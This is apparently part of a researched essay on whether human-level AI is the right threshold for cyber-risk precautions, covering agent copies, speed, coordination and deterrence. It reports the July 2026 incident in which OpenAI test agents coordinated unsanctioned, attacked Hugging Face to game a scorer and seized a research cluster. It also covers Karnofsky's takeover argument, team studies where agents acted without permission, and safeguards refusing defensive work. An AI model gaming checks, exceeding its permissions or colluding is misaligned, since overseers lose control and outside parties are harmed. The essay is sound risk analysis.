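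That percentage measures the amount of work, not its importance. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from looking at a network to attacking it and what data to take. Claude also made mistakes that would embarrass a human hacker: it exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its results, and only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

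Claude invented passwords, which would soon get a human spy dismissed. The group tolerated this because Claude did so much of the routine work, at a speed no human team could match. In the extortion case, the agent may have supplied skill that the criminal lacked. In the espionage case, it supplied labour to people who could have done the work themselves, only more slowly. An agent can do harm in either way without being as good as a professional.

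Both accounts depend on Anthropic's own records. The company can detect people who misuse its service, but not criminals who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, so nobody can work out from these cases how common such attacks were. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted more cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026.

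The two campaigns are good evidence that the human-equivalence threshold triggers too late for ordinary crime and spying, but weaker evidence about catastrophes. Neither did anything like the damage of NotPetya, and an attack on that scale may require an agent, or a team, at least as good as the Russian officers who carried out NotPetya.

### Uneven skills and the chess precedent

Even GPT-6 Astra, which got through Zero Energy on every completed run, has surprising gaps. The security company Irregular tested its ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, using challenges in four grades of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium, 39% on Hard and 0% on Elite. It would seem very odd for a human tester to do better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular's grades apparently don't match how difficult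 the challenges are for the model.

An agent can also succeed without the skills a person would need. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov almost certainly had the better feel for a position, but Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second. Someone waiting for computers to match a grandmaster's intuition would have missed the point at which they began to win.

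Strong programs can also have serious weaknesses. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games of Go against a program that could beat the best professionals. Pelrine slowly surrounded a large group of the program's stones while playing elsewhere on the board as a distraction, and the program did not respond to a danger that a human beginner would probably have seen.

The old server in the university study is a small example of this. ARTEMIS was worse than the professionals at using web pages, and that limitation led it to a method that worked where theirs had failed. Similarly, an agent with poor judgement about where to look may compensate by looking everywhere. Its overall results may match a professional's even though hardly any of its individual skills do.

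"Human level" is therefore a wide, uneven range of capability rather than a single point. An agent enters that range when it first beats a professional at some part of the job, and leaves it only when professionals no longer beat it at anything that matters. Agents entered it years ago in some parts of hacking, and the Elite challenges suggest that they are still in it.

The phrase "human-equivalent capability" is reasonable in conversation but works less well as a threshold. People who use it can answer that they never meant it so precisely. A hospital director learns more from "it can break in like a professional" than from a benchmark score of 59%, and governments need words that voters and ministers understand. The unevenness also matters less once an agent is far ahead, just as nobody now needs to ask which parts of chess computers are good at. But officials have to decide about precautions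 while agents are still ahead of people at some steps and behind at others, which is when the phrase gives them the least guidance.

### Does the weakest step protect us?

Another reply is that uneven skills make agents less dangerous, because an attack is a chain of steps and an agent that can't do one of them will fail, however good it is at the rest. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put tasks in order or recover from their own errors. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved 20 of 22 separate challenges at least once but averaged 59% on Irregular's longer scenarios.

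An agent can be reliable at most individual steps and still usually fail to complete a long chain of them. If it has a 95% chance of success at each of 32 independent steps, it completes all of them only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes them 72% of the time. If it always succeeds at 31 steps but has a 10% chance at the last, it completes the chain 10% of the time.

But a step the agent usually fails protects a network only if the agent gets just one try at it. An agent that can tell when it has failed, and can try a step with a 10% success rate twenty times, has an 88% chance of getting through at least once. If nobody is watching the network, the agent can keep trying. Active defenders matter most here, because repeated failures are easy to notice and a defender can shut the intruder out after the third.

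The agent may also find a route that avoids the step, or a person may do the step instead. The Chinese group's operators, for example, checked Claude's claims and threw out the false ones. If Claude had worked alone, its unreliability would have ruined many operations, but the group lost only some staff time. A test of an agent working alone would have found the weakness and could have led someone to conclude, wrongly, that the agent wasn't yet useful to spies.

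## What changes when one agent can run as thousands of copies?

The easiest way to give an agent more tries is to run more copies of it. Copies, also called instances, are simultaneous runs of the same model. They have the same skills, but each has its own task and record of what it has done. Someone with a working agent only has to pay for more computing time to add copies, whereas a gang that wants another skilled hacker has to find one, trust them and give them a share of the money.

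Copies of an agent can make more attempts at the same task, attack more targets at once, or divide the work on a single target. Comparing the agent with one malicious human leaves out all three.

### Five attempts or five hundred

Suppose each attempt at a break-in has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds of another, then:

> chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

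If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, five attempts succeed at least once about 5% of the time, and 500 attempts about 99% of the time. A person who can make five attempts a year would need a century to make 500. An agent no more skilful than that person could make them all in a day by running as 500 copies.

But copies of one model are unlikely to be independent. They have the same training, so they tend to have the same ideas and overlook the same things. Suppose there is a 60% chance that their approach cannot work at all, perhaps because the target has already fixed the flaw they all rely on. Otherwise, each attempt has a 2.5% chance. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, because 0.4 × 2.5% = 1%, but the chance that 500 attempts succeed at least once is much lower:

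> 0.4 × (1 − 0.975^500) ≈ 40%

Extra copies can't raise this any further, because in the other 60% of cases they all fail.

| | Independent attempts | Attempts with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in 5 attempts | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| At least one success in 50 attempts | 39% | 29% |
| At least one success in 500 attempts | 99% | 40% |
| Average number of successes in 500 attempts | 5 | 5 |

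The shared flaw barely changes the chance of success with five attempts, but it cuts that chance by more than half with 500. An estimate scaled up from a single agent's success rate can greatly exaggerate what many copies will achieve. An attacker can recover some of the loss by trying different approaches. If two approaches each have an independent 60% chance of being hopeless, at least one is workable 64% of the time.

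Correlated mistakes can hurt defenders too. Suppose a bank requires two clerks to approve every large payment, and each clerk wrongly approves 1% of forged invoices. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only one forgery in 10,000. If the bank replaces them with two copies of a model that has the same 1% error rate, a forgery that fools one copy will probably fool the other, so the pair may approve close to 1% of forgeries.

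### More targets at once

A skilled human attacker has to choose targets carefully, because time spent on one company can't be spent on another. Suppose an attempt takes eight hours and has a 1% chance of success. At $60 an hour, roughly what a professional tester costs, the attacker spends an average of $48,000 per success and would lose money on victims who can't pay that much. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS, an agent tested on a university network, cost $18 an hour. At that price, the attacker would break even at $14,400.

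The break-even point is probably falling quickly. The research institute Epoch AI reports in *Economic impact of AI* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Its figures come from tests of maths, science and games of skill, but if hacking follows the same trend, then a year later the same attempt would break even at about $1,100. Small clinics and family firms that no skilled criminal would spend a day on would then become worth attacking.

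A shared flaw has a different effect when the copies attack 500 separate companies instead of one. The average is five break-ins whether the attempts are independent or all depend on the same flaw. Independent attempts will nearly always produce a handful, while attempts that depend on the same flaw will usually produce none, and otherwise about a dozen at once. Companies that buy the same software also share its weaknesses, which is partly why NotPetya did so much damage in a few days. Repair firms and insurers can cope with a dozen victims over a year much more easily than with a dozen on the same morning.

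### Sharing the work on one target

Copies that work together can finish sooner, but only as far as the work divides. A rule named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl gives the limit. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence, N workers finish it faster than one worker by a factor of:

> 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

If a tenth of a job must be done in sequence, ten copies finish it about five times as fast as one. A thousand copies are 9.9 times as fast, and no number of copies can exceed ten times. Copies therefore help more with searching a million lines of code for mistakes, which is easy to divide, than with a break-in where each step depends on what the last one revealed. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* applies similar reasoning to research, where the difficulty of dividing and recombining work could limit what millions of virtual researchers achieve.

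Besides saving time, cooperation can make every copy more capable. If one copy finds a way in, perhaps by luck, it can tell the others, and then they can all use it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, some of them impossible, and meant each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board. One agent set it up on 8 July, and by the end of 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that escalated on 11 July and ended two days later, when the company shut them out. Some agents looked for passwords and others for software flaws, while a few coordinators assigned tasks. They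 posted "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other, but they still overwrote one another's work, and one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, about a week after the attack, as Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) also reports.

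METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar skill probably could not have reached alone. One reason is that agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. Some looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. A human gang would struggle to find members willing to give up their own share so that strangers could learn something.

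Being copies probably helped the agents cooperate. They often understood each other's cryptic messages at once, and METR suggests this was because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model.

The agents' similarity may also have contributed to a large shared mistake. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answer to every exercise. But they had read in a research paper that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI wasn't running that check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around it, and having so many of them didn't correct the error.

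OpenAI quotes some agents that called the attack unethical and refused to take part. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined.

METR couldn't tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. METR also had to rely on AI to read most of the records, and it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It warns that this may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

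### Could human-level AI threaten civilisation by numbers alone?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky asked what would happen if AI systems attacked humanity, setting aside whether they would want to. He assumed that each system had only the abilities of a human remote worker. He concluded that they could still win, because they could come to rival humanity in numbers and resources.

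The estimate rests on AI systems needing far more computation to train than to run. Karnofsky supposed that training the first human-level system, around 2036, would take 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each.

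That would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the number to grow as the copies earned money to rent more computers and found ways to use them more efficiently. He compared the copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

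These figures are very uncertain. They come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates AI's computing needs partly by comparison with the human brain. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run, which is the report's central estimate, the same training budget would support only 30 million copies. Karnofsky notes that the report's other central assumptions would raise that number, because they imply a larger training run.

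Newer estimates start from real hardware. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens, or small chunks of text, each day. It divided this by the number of tokens in a person's working day. The result was about 80 million workers when the day was measured by a person's thoughts, at 380 words a minute. It was between 2.4 million and 24 million when the day was measured by the tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks. Epoch AI settled on about 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. A calculation based on the brain's computing power would have given only about 100,000.

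A year later, Epoch AI estimated that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using smaller, more efficient ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027, one leading company will be able to run about a million copies on 6% of its computing power, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. These copies would be superintelligent, so they go beyond Karnofsky's argument, but the forecast shows that the number of copies can understate how much work they do.

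Karnofsky's numbers therefore no longer look far-fetched. But these are counts of how many copies the hardware could run. The copies aren't equal to human workers, and Epoch AI stresses that current systems can't do everything people do. The counts also don't show how many copies a criminal could run, since he is limited to what he can rent or steal. A developer's whole fleet would become hostile only if the copies shared a harmful goal, which Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument.

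The most obvious objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky replies that the AIs could persuade, pay or threaten people into renting servers for them, or could make a company's computers appear to be doing their normal work. The July intrusion gives some evidence for each side. On 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't establish. All eleven main coordinators METR had identified were gone by then, and the attack soon faded. But other agents kept going, and by 19 July they had gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

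Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will keep each other in check. Karnofsky answers that this fails if the AIs side with one another against people. Nobody knows whether systems from rival developers would do so. METR saw a milder version of the problem when its GPT-5.6 Sol analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were investigating. One failed to make clear that an agent's plainly deceptive act was deceptive. A defender that relies on copies of the attacker's model may have to allow for this bias.

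Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an attack, but he doubts they would be enough. In civil wars and revolutions, people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

The older case for worrying about AI depends on ability rather than numbers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence with "cognitive superpowers", such as designing better versions of itself, manipulating people and inventing weapons that no army could resist. Someone who thinks only such a system is a grave danger can accept Karnofsky's arithmetic and still reject his conclusion. The world already contains billions of human-level minds, and they control the armies, power stations and police. On this view, a hundred million more would be a serious nuisance, but people could anticipate all their ideas.

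Large numbers are a poor substitute for some kinds of ability. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. Most of the voters couldn't recognise the best move when somebody suggested it, so adding more voters wouldn't have helped much.

A group can do far better than its average member when one success is enough and everyone can recognise it. Hacking is often like this. An agent that finds a password can test it and pass it on to hundreds of others. Growing a virus is much less like this, because failures are slow to appear and hard to diagnose.

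This is a reason to doubt that only superhuman AI is dangerous. A model with human-level skill could be a grave danger if enough copies of it shared a goal and ran on computers that people couldn't switch off. But human-level skill doesn't guarantee any of these conditions, so Karnofsky's argument doesn't show that it is enough by itself to make a model dangerous.

### Do groups behave like their members?

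A group of agents may be harmful even if each agent is harmless. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine. The job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. The team's manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. All the agents ran on the same model, so the model couldn't explain any difference between the team and the single agent.

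To save money, the teams mostly sacrificed more patients than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less with the other two models.

More capable models don't make more dangerous teams on every task. When the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's behaviour in a team on one task therefore doesn't predict its behaviour in a team on another, let alone how it behaves on its own.

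Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for somebody else, which psychologists first studied in human bystanders. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing sick patients, or to fix it when they did notice. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but much less on the news task.

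Most teams returned to about the level of a single agent when one agent was put in charge of the safety of the whole program and the manager wrote down the safety requirements at the start. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, nor did a group chat. The experiments covered only Claude models, and another Claude model judged the agents' conduct from their records.

Each of these agents did its own part without a harmful goal, much as employees do in an organisation before an accident. Comparing the agents with a malicious human would not reveal this kind of harm in advance.

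*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people but have to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared a single agent acting for everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent, across 77 scenarios. The teams did worse in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5, for example, the single agent got 64% of the maximum possible value out of a shared computing budget, while teams whose agents could message each other got 30%.

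Most agents in the larger teams did nothing. As teams sharing the budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models also cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission, an average of four to seven times per run. When arranging group meals and trips, the Claude teams made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the runs.

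These results are evidence against estimating what a group of copies can do by multiplying one agent's abilities by the number of copies. Sixteen agents that mostly wait for each other get much less done than sixteen workers. But the results may understate the risk of an attack, because these agents served people with competing wishes, while a criminal's copies would all work for the same person.

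Poor coordination was also fairly easy to fix. Adding a team leader improved the use of the budget at every team size. In the clinic, extra instructions, such as finishing a booking before ending the call, raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. An attacker can write such instructions too, so poor coordination is weak protection against misuse, where somebody sets the goal and can reorganise the group when it fails. It may be better protection against misaligned agents that find each other by chance, but the agents in July soon had coordinators that nobody had appointed.

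### What does testing a single agent miss?

Testing one agent at a time can't show how agents behave when they meet. Before July, an evaluator could have run the same hacking exercise on one isolated agent and learned something about its skill and willingness to cheat. But the evaluator wouldn't have seen it take orders from a stranger on a message board, because it would have had no contact with other agents.

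OpenAI gives an example of how readily that happened. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission. Testers running the first agent alone might have stopped at the pause and recorded it as good behaviour.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss in a small test. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000, a test of 100 runs has a 1% chance of showing it. If a company then launches 20,000 copies, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them will do it. The consequences might end there if that agent works alone, but if the copies can communicate, the others can use what it discovers. In July, hundreds of agents changed course within hours of learning that one of them had found a way to get data out of Hugging Face.

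The choice of tasks also matters. OpenAI's test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. A test with only solvable exercises would probably have produced far less of this behaviour, because the agents that went looking for help mostly had hopeless tasks.

Combining different models can cause problems too. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an adversary combined two individually safe models to carry out harmful tasks that neither could do reliably alone. A developer that tests only its own model can't rule this out.

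Testing agents in groups is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of compute and can't cover every arrangement. Running the 74 scenarios in Paliskara and colleagues' benchmark once with teams of Claude Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Even then, as the sepsis and news tasks showed, a team that does well on one task may do badly on another.

### Cost and visibility

Computing costs limit how many copies an attacker can use, especially for long tasks. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a test in which models rebuild real software. A single run of one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600. Five hundred such runs would cost $1.3 million, which is too much for most criminals but not for a state. Shorter attacks are much cheaper. Breaking into Zero Energy typically cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so 500 runs would cost $84,000, which one successful ransom could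 cover. Misaligned agents may not have to pay at all, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran at OpenAI's expense.

Large numbers also attract attention. Suppose that an attacker tries one target repeatedly, with a 1% chance of success each time, and that each failure has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then blocks the attack for good. The chance of ever succeeding is:

> 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

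Detection can limit an attacker more than lack of skill does. At least one of 500 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded without the defender, but the defender reduces the chance of success to about one in six, even if the attacker has unlimited attempts.

But someone has to recognise what they see. An OpenAI team had observed message-board activity in late May. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed an internal service, and security staff rebuilt it. The rebuild happened to wipe an earlier message board. The people leading the response didn't know how significant the agents' communication was, so the tests resumed and the agents set up another board. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

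The calculation also assumes that the attempts come one after another. If 500 copies try at the same moment, the defender can't learn of the first failure in time to stop the rest. If they attack 500 different companies, a warning at one protects the others only if the companies share it quickly.

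## What changes when an agent works faster than people can respond?

Many defences work only if somebody acts before the harm is complete. A burglar alarm, for example, calls a guard, who has to arrive before the burglar leaves. Similarly, a company that notices an intruder in its network on Tuesday can lock the stolen account before the intruder copies the customer files on Friday.

Speed is therefore separate from skill. Two intruders may know the same tricks, but the one who works ten times as fast may be gone before anyone looks. The human-equivalence threshold is based on what they can do and doesn't account for how long they take.

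### A race against detection

Suppose a company detects intruders at random, after ten days on average. On any given day, it has about a 9.5% chance of noticing an intruder it has missed so far. If an intruder needs T days and detection takes D days on average, then:

> chance of finishing unseen = e^(−T/D)

An intruder who needs 30 days has about a 5% chance of finishing undetected, and one who needs three days has about a 74% chance. The chance depends only on the ratio of the time the intruder needs (T) to the average time to detection (D), so working ten times as fast helps the intruder as much as being ten times as hard to notice. To bring the faster intruder's chance back down to 5%, the company would have to detect intruders after one day on average.

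A company can notice an intruder before it is able to stop one. If the alarm goes off on a Friday evening, it may need another two days to respond.

| Time the intruder needs | Finishes before detection | Finishes before a response two days later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5% | 6% |
| 3 days | 74% | 90% |
| 3 hours | 99% | 100% |

The two-day delay makes little difference against the slow intruder. Against the one who needs three hours, even instant detection would be useless.

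The formula assumes that the risk of detection depends on elapsed time, as it does if staff inspect the network once in a while. But some monitoring reacts to each action an intruder takes. Suppose a break-in takes 3,000 actions, such as trying a password or opening a file, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of setting off an alarm that shuts the intruder out at once. The chance of finishing is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, whether the actions take a month or an afternoon. Working faster may even lower that chance, because a thousand logins a minute look unusual.

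Monitoring in practice usually combines software that raises an alarm immediately with a person who reads it the next morning. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. If each action had carried a one in 1,000 chance of a shutdown, the agents would almost certainly have been stopped within the first 5,000. The failures left evidence, but this protects a company only if it leads to a response in time.

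### How long do defenders have?

Ten days is a realistic figure for detection. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reported that in the cases it investigated in 2024, intruders had been inside networks for a median of 11 days before discovery, down from 416 days in 2011. Part of that drop doesn't reflect better detection, because ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand money. The median also leaves out intruders nobody found.

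Defenders also have less time to repair known flaws. Mandiant found that the average time between a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023.

Neither trend separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Most of the change came before AI agents could do much hacking, so AI can't be its main cause. These figures also stop too early to show how much AI has sped up attacks since.

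### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, many security experts feared that attackers would use AI to exploit two flaws in PHP faster than people could fix them. PHP is a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites. Under the right conditions, the flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, let a stranger take control of a web server without a password.

The defenders lost much of their long head start to disagreement. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it, and every proposed repair risked breaking something else. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't reach it, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this a structural failure.

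AI-assisted audits in 2026 ended the uncertainty. On 11 August a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault. The foundation's security staff made the repair their top priority, but it still took 71 days. AI helped them check and sort the reports, while people made every decision and worked on every patch. Faster searching for flaws had also given the team more to read, including more than 100 reports since July that were wrong, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

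The developers planned to release the fix on 22 October, but news of the flaws began to spread online two days earlier. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it. The foundation accuses Chainguard, a software distributor with advance access, of releasing the fix early, on 21 October, when attackers could study it but most users couldn't yet install it. PHP's developers brought their own release forward to the same day.

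Attackers had already started. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and millions by the following day (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

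Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline, and Japanese banks and airlines suspended some services. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), many operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP and where to get the fix.

Yet the wave of break-ins didn't come. The vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency told reporters that he had expected attackers to move much faster. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, one researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks by 26 October, on decoy servers he had deliberately made easy to break into. By then there was no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation, and the security firm Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim about a breached European government agency.

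The main obstacle for attackers was reliability. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) explains that no public attack program yet worked dependably on an ordinary PHP server. Attackers could send the same request to a million machines in an afternoon, but they still had to work out how to make it succeed on each kind. A small security company built a working attack in less than a day, and another, Trail of Bits, reportedly had one that worked on normal business servers. Trail of Bits kept its program private, which probably helped, as did the rush to install the fix, but we can't test what would have happened without them.

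### What happened after 26 October?

Two days later, the Israeli security firm Dream described a campaign by suspected Chinese hackers. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that the attackers found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet and narrowed them down to 240 targets in four countries. They broke into 24 of these by combining the PHP flaws with an already public flaw in Linux. On 22, they only left a hidden way back in. They concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

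Most of these attacks took place on 23 and 24 October, so the intruders were already inside while experts were saying, accurately, that nobody had reported a breach. Five days without reports is weak evidence of safety when the typical intruder goes unnoticed for longer than that.

There is also some evidence that AI helped in the campaign. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), which counts one more victim than Greig does, reports that the attackers had installed Claude Code and a hacking tool set up to use Chinese models, and that the style of nearly 40 of their scripts suggested AI had helped write them. AI probably saved them time, but this evidence doesn't show how much. The attackers had also written their own version of the attack for one make of firewall, so they were not beginners. Dream's account is the most detailed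 of a real breach, and the US cybersecurity agency declined to comment on it. Separately, the security firm GreyNoise counted at least six successful uses of the flaws.

The public learned of another serious PHP flaw two days after the October fixes, and almost four weeks later, in November, the project was still preparing to release the update, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether October had been an emergency or an overreaction.

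The fear that AI would let anyone break into most of the web within hours was wrong, at least for these flaws. But a capable group took control of two dozen firewalls within about three days of the fix, so the quiet first days were not a good reason for defenders to relax.

### Who gains more from speed?

Speed can help an attacker a great deal, because the attacker needs only one method that works and defenders need time to install a fix on every machine. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable servers each week. After one day, 91% of them are still open to attack, but after four weeks only 6% are.

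Speed gives an attacker much less of an advantage if many servers never get the fix. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never get it, partly because the PHP project no longer updates old versions. If half of the servers are never fixed and the others are fixed at the same rate as before, an attack that is ready after one day finds 95% of all the servers open, and one that takes four weeks still finds 53% open. Slow attackers can therefore succeed against neglected machines too, so AI doesn't account for all of the defenders' exposure. Gekker and colleagues also note that cost, distribution and an organisation's limited capacity can delay a fix or prevent people from adopting it.

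Defenders gain most from speed when one team can protect many sites at once. On the day PHP released its fix, Stewart (2026), in *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, told customers of the large hosting service that they didn't need to do anything. CrowdSec had begun blocking suspicious requests for its users almost four hours before the fix came out. A small firm that runs its own server and has no technical staff gets neither kind of protection unless it pays somebody for it.

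AI can also help defenders understand an attack sooner after they notice it. CSIS reports that after the July intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. This would let defenders respond sooner, which matters most against a fast intruder. Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards classified it as hacking, so the company switched to a freely available Chinese model. Safeguards that can't distinguish defenders from attackers may therefore slow defenders during an emergency.

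Another advantage for defenders is that they can search their own software for flaws before anyone attacks it. In a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. The PHP developers got their warning in the same way. If Calif's researcher had been a criminal, attackers would have had the 71 days to exploit the flaw.

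Faster AI probably favours attackers in the days after a flaw becomes public, especially against organisations that are slow to install fixes. It may favour defenders over several years, if they find and fix most flaws before attackers find them. However, finding flaws faster does little for an organisation that can't install fixes quickly.

### When people or physical work set the pace

A fast agent can't speed up steps it doesn't control. Suppose a bank holds every large payment to a new supplier for 24 hours. A dishonest clerk who needs eight hours to forge the paperwork would take 32 hours to complete the theft. An agent that forges it in one minute would still take just over 24 hours, and the bank would have just as long to check the payment. Physical work can impose similar delays, since faster advice doesn't make cells grow or centrifuges enrich uranium any faster.

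Human approval slows an agent down only if the agent must wait until a person says yes. A short deadline for objections, like the 40 seconds one agent allowed during the July attack, would leave a human supervisor with almost no control. Too many requests can also undermine approval. A reviewer who receives 5,000 requests in an eight-hour day has less than six seconds for each, which is too little time to think about it. CSIS raises a similar worry about military systems. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and CSIS recommends testing whether that judgment remains meaningful when AI shortens the time available to decide.

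Approval also slows defenders, as the PHP developers found. One way to reduce the delay is to let software take steps that are easy to undo without waiting for approval. If a program wrongly locks an employee's account overnight, somebody can unlock it in the morning. But a bad change to PHP's memory management could break millions of websites, so it makes sense for a person to approve changes to that code, even during an attack.

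## Can an AI agent be deterred?

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actors expect to lose more than they gain. Bank clerks who could steal from a customer usually don't, partly because they could go to prison. Deterrence restrains many capable people, but it may not restrain software at all, and the human-equivalence threshold doesn't reflect this difference.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 clerks who could each commit a fraud. Twenty are tempted, and fear of prison stops 15 of them, which leaves five frauds. If the bank replaces the clerks with AI agents that are equally skilled and tempted equally often but fear nothing, there will be 20 frauds. But if the agents are never tempted, their lack of fear makes no difference.

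### How punishment deters people

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker treated crime as a choice like any other. In its simplest form, Becker's model predicts that a person will offend if:

> gain > chance of punishment × cost of punishment

Suppose a clerk could steal €10,000, and punishment would be as bad for the clerk as losing €50,000. With a 10% chance of punishment, the expected cost is €5,000, so the theft pays. The bank could raise the chance to 30% with better audits, or lawmakers could triple the penalty. Either change raises the expected cost to €15,000, and the theft no longer pays.

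The two changes deter equally well in the formula, but not in practice. In a 2013 review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. A clerk who expects to get away with a theft may hardly think about the punishment.

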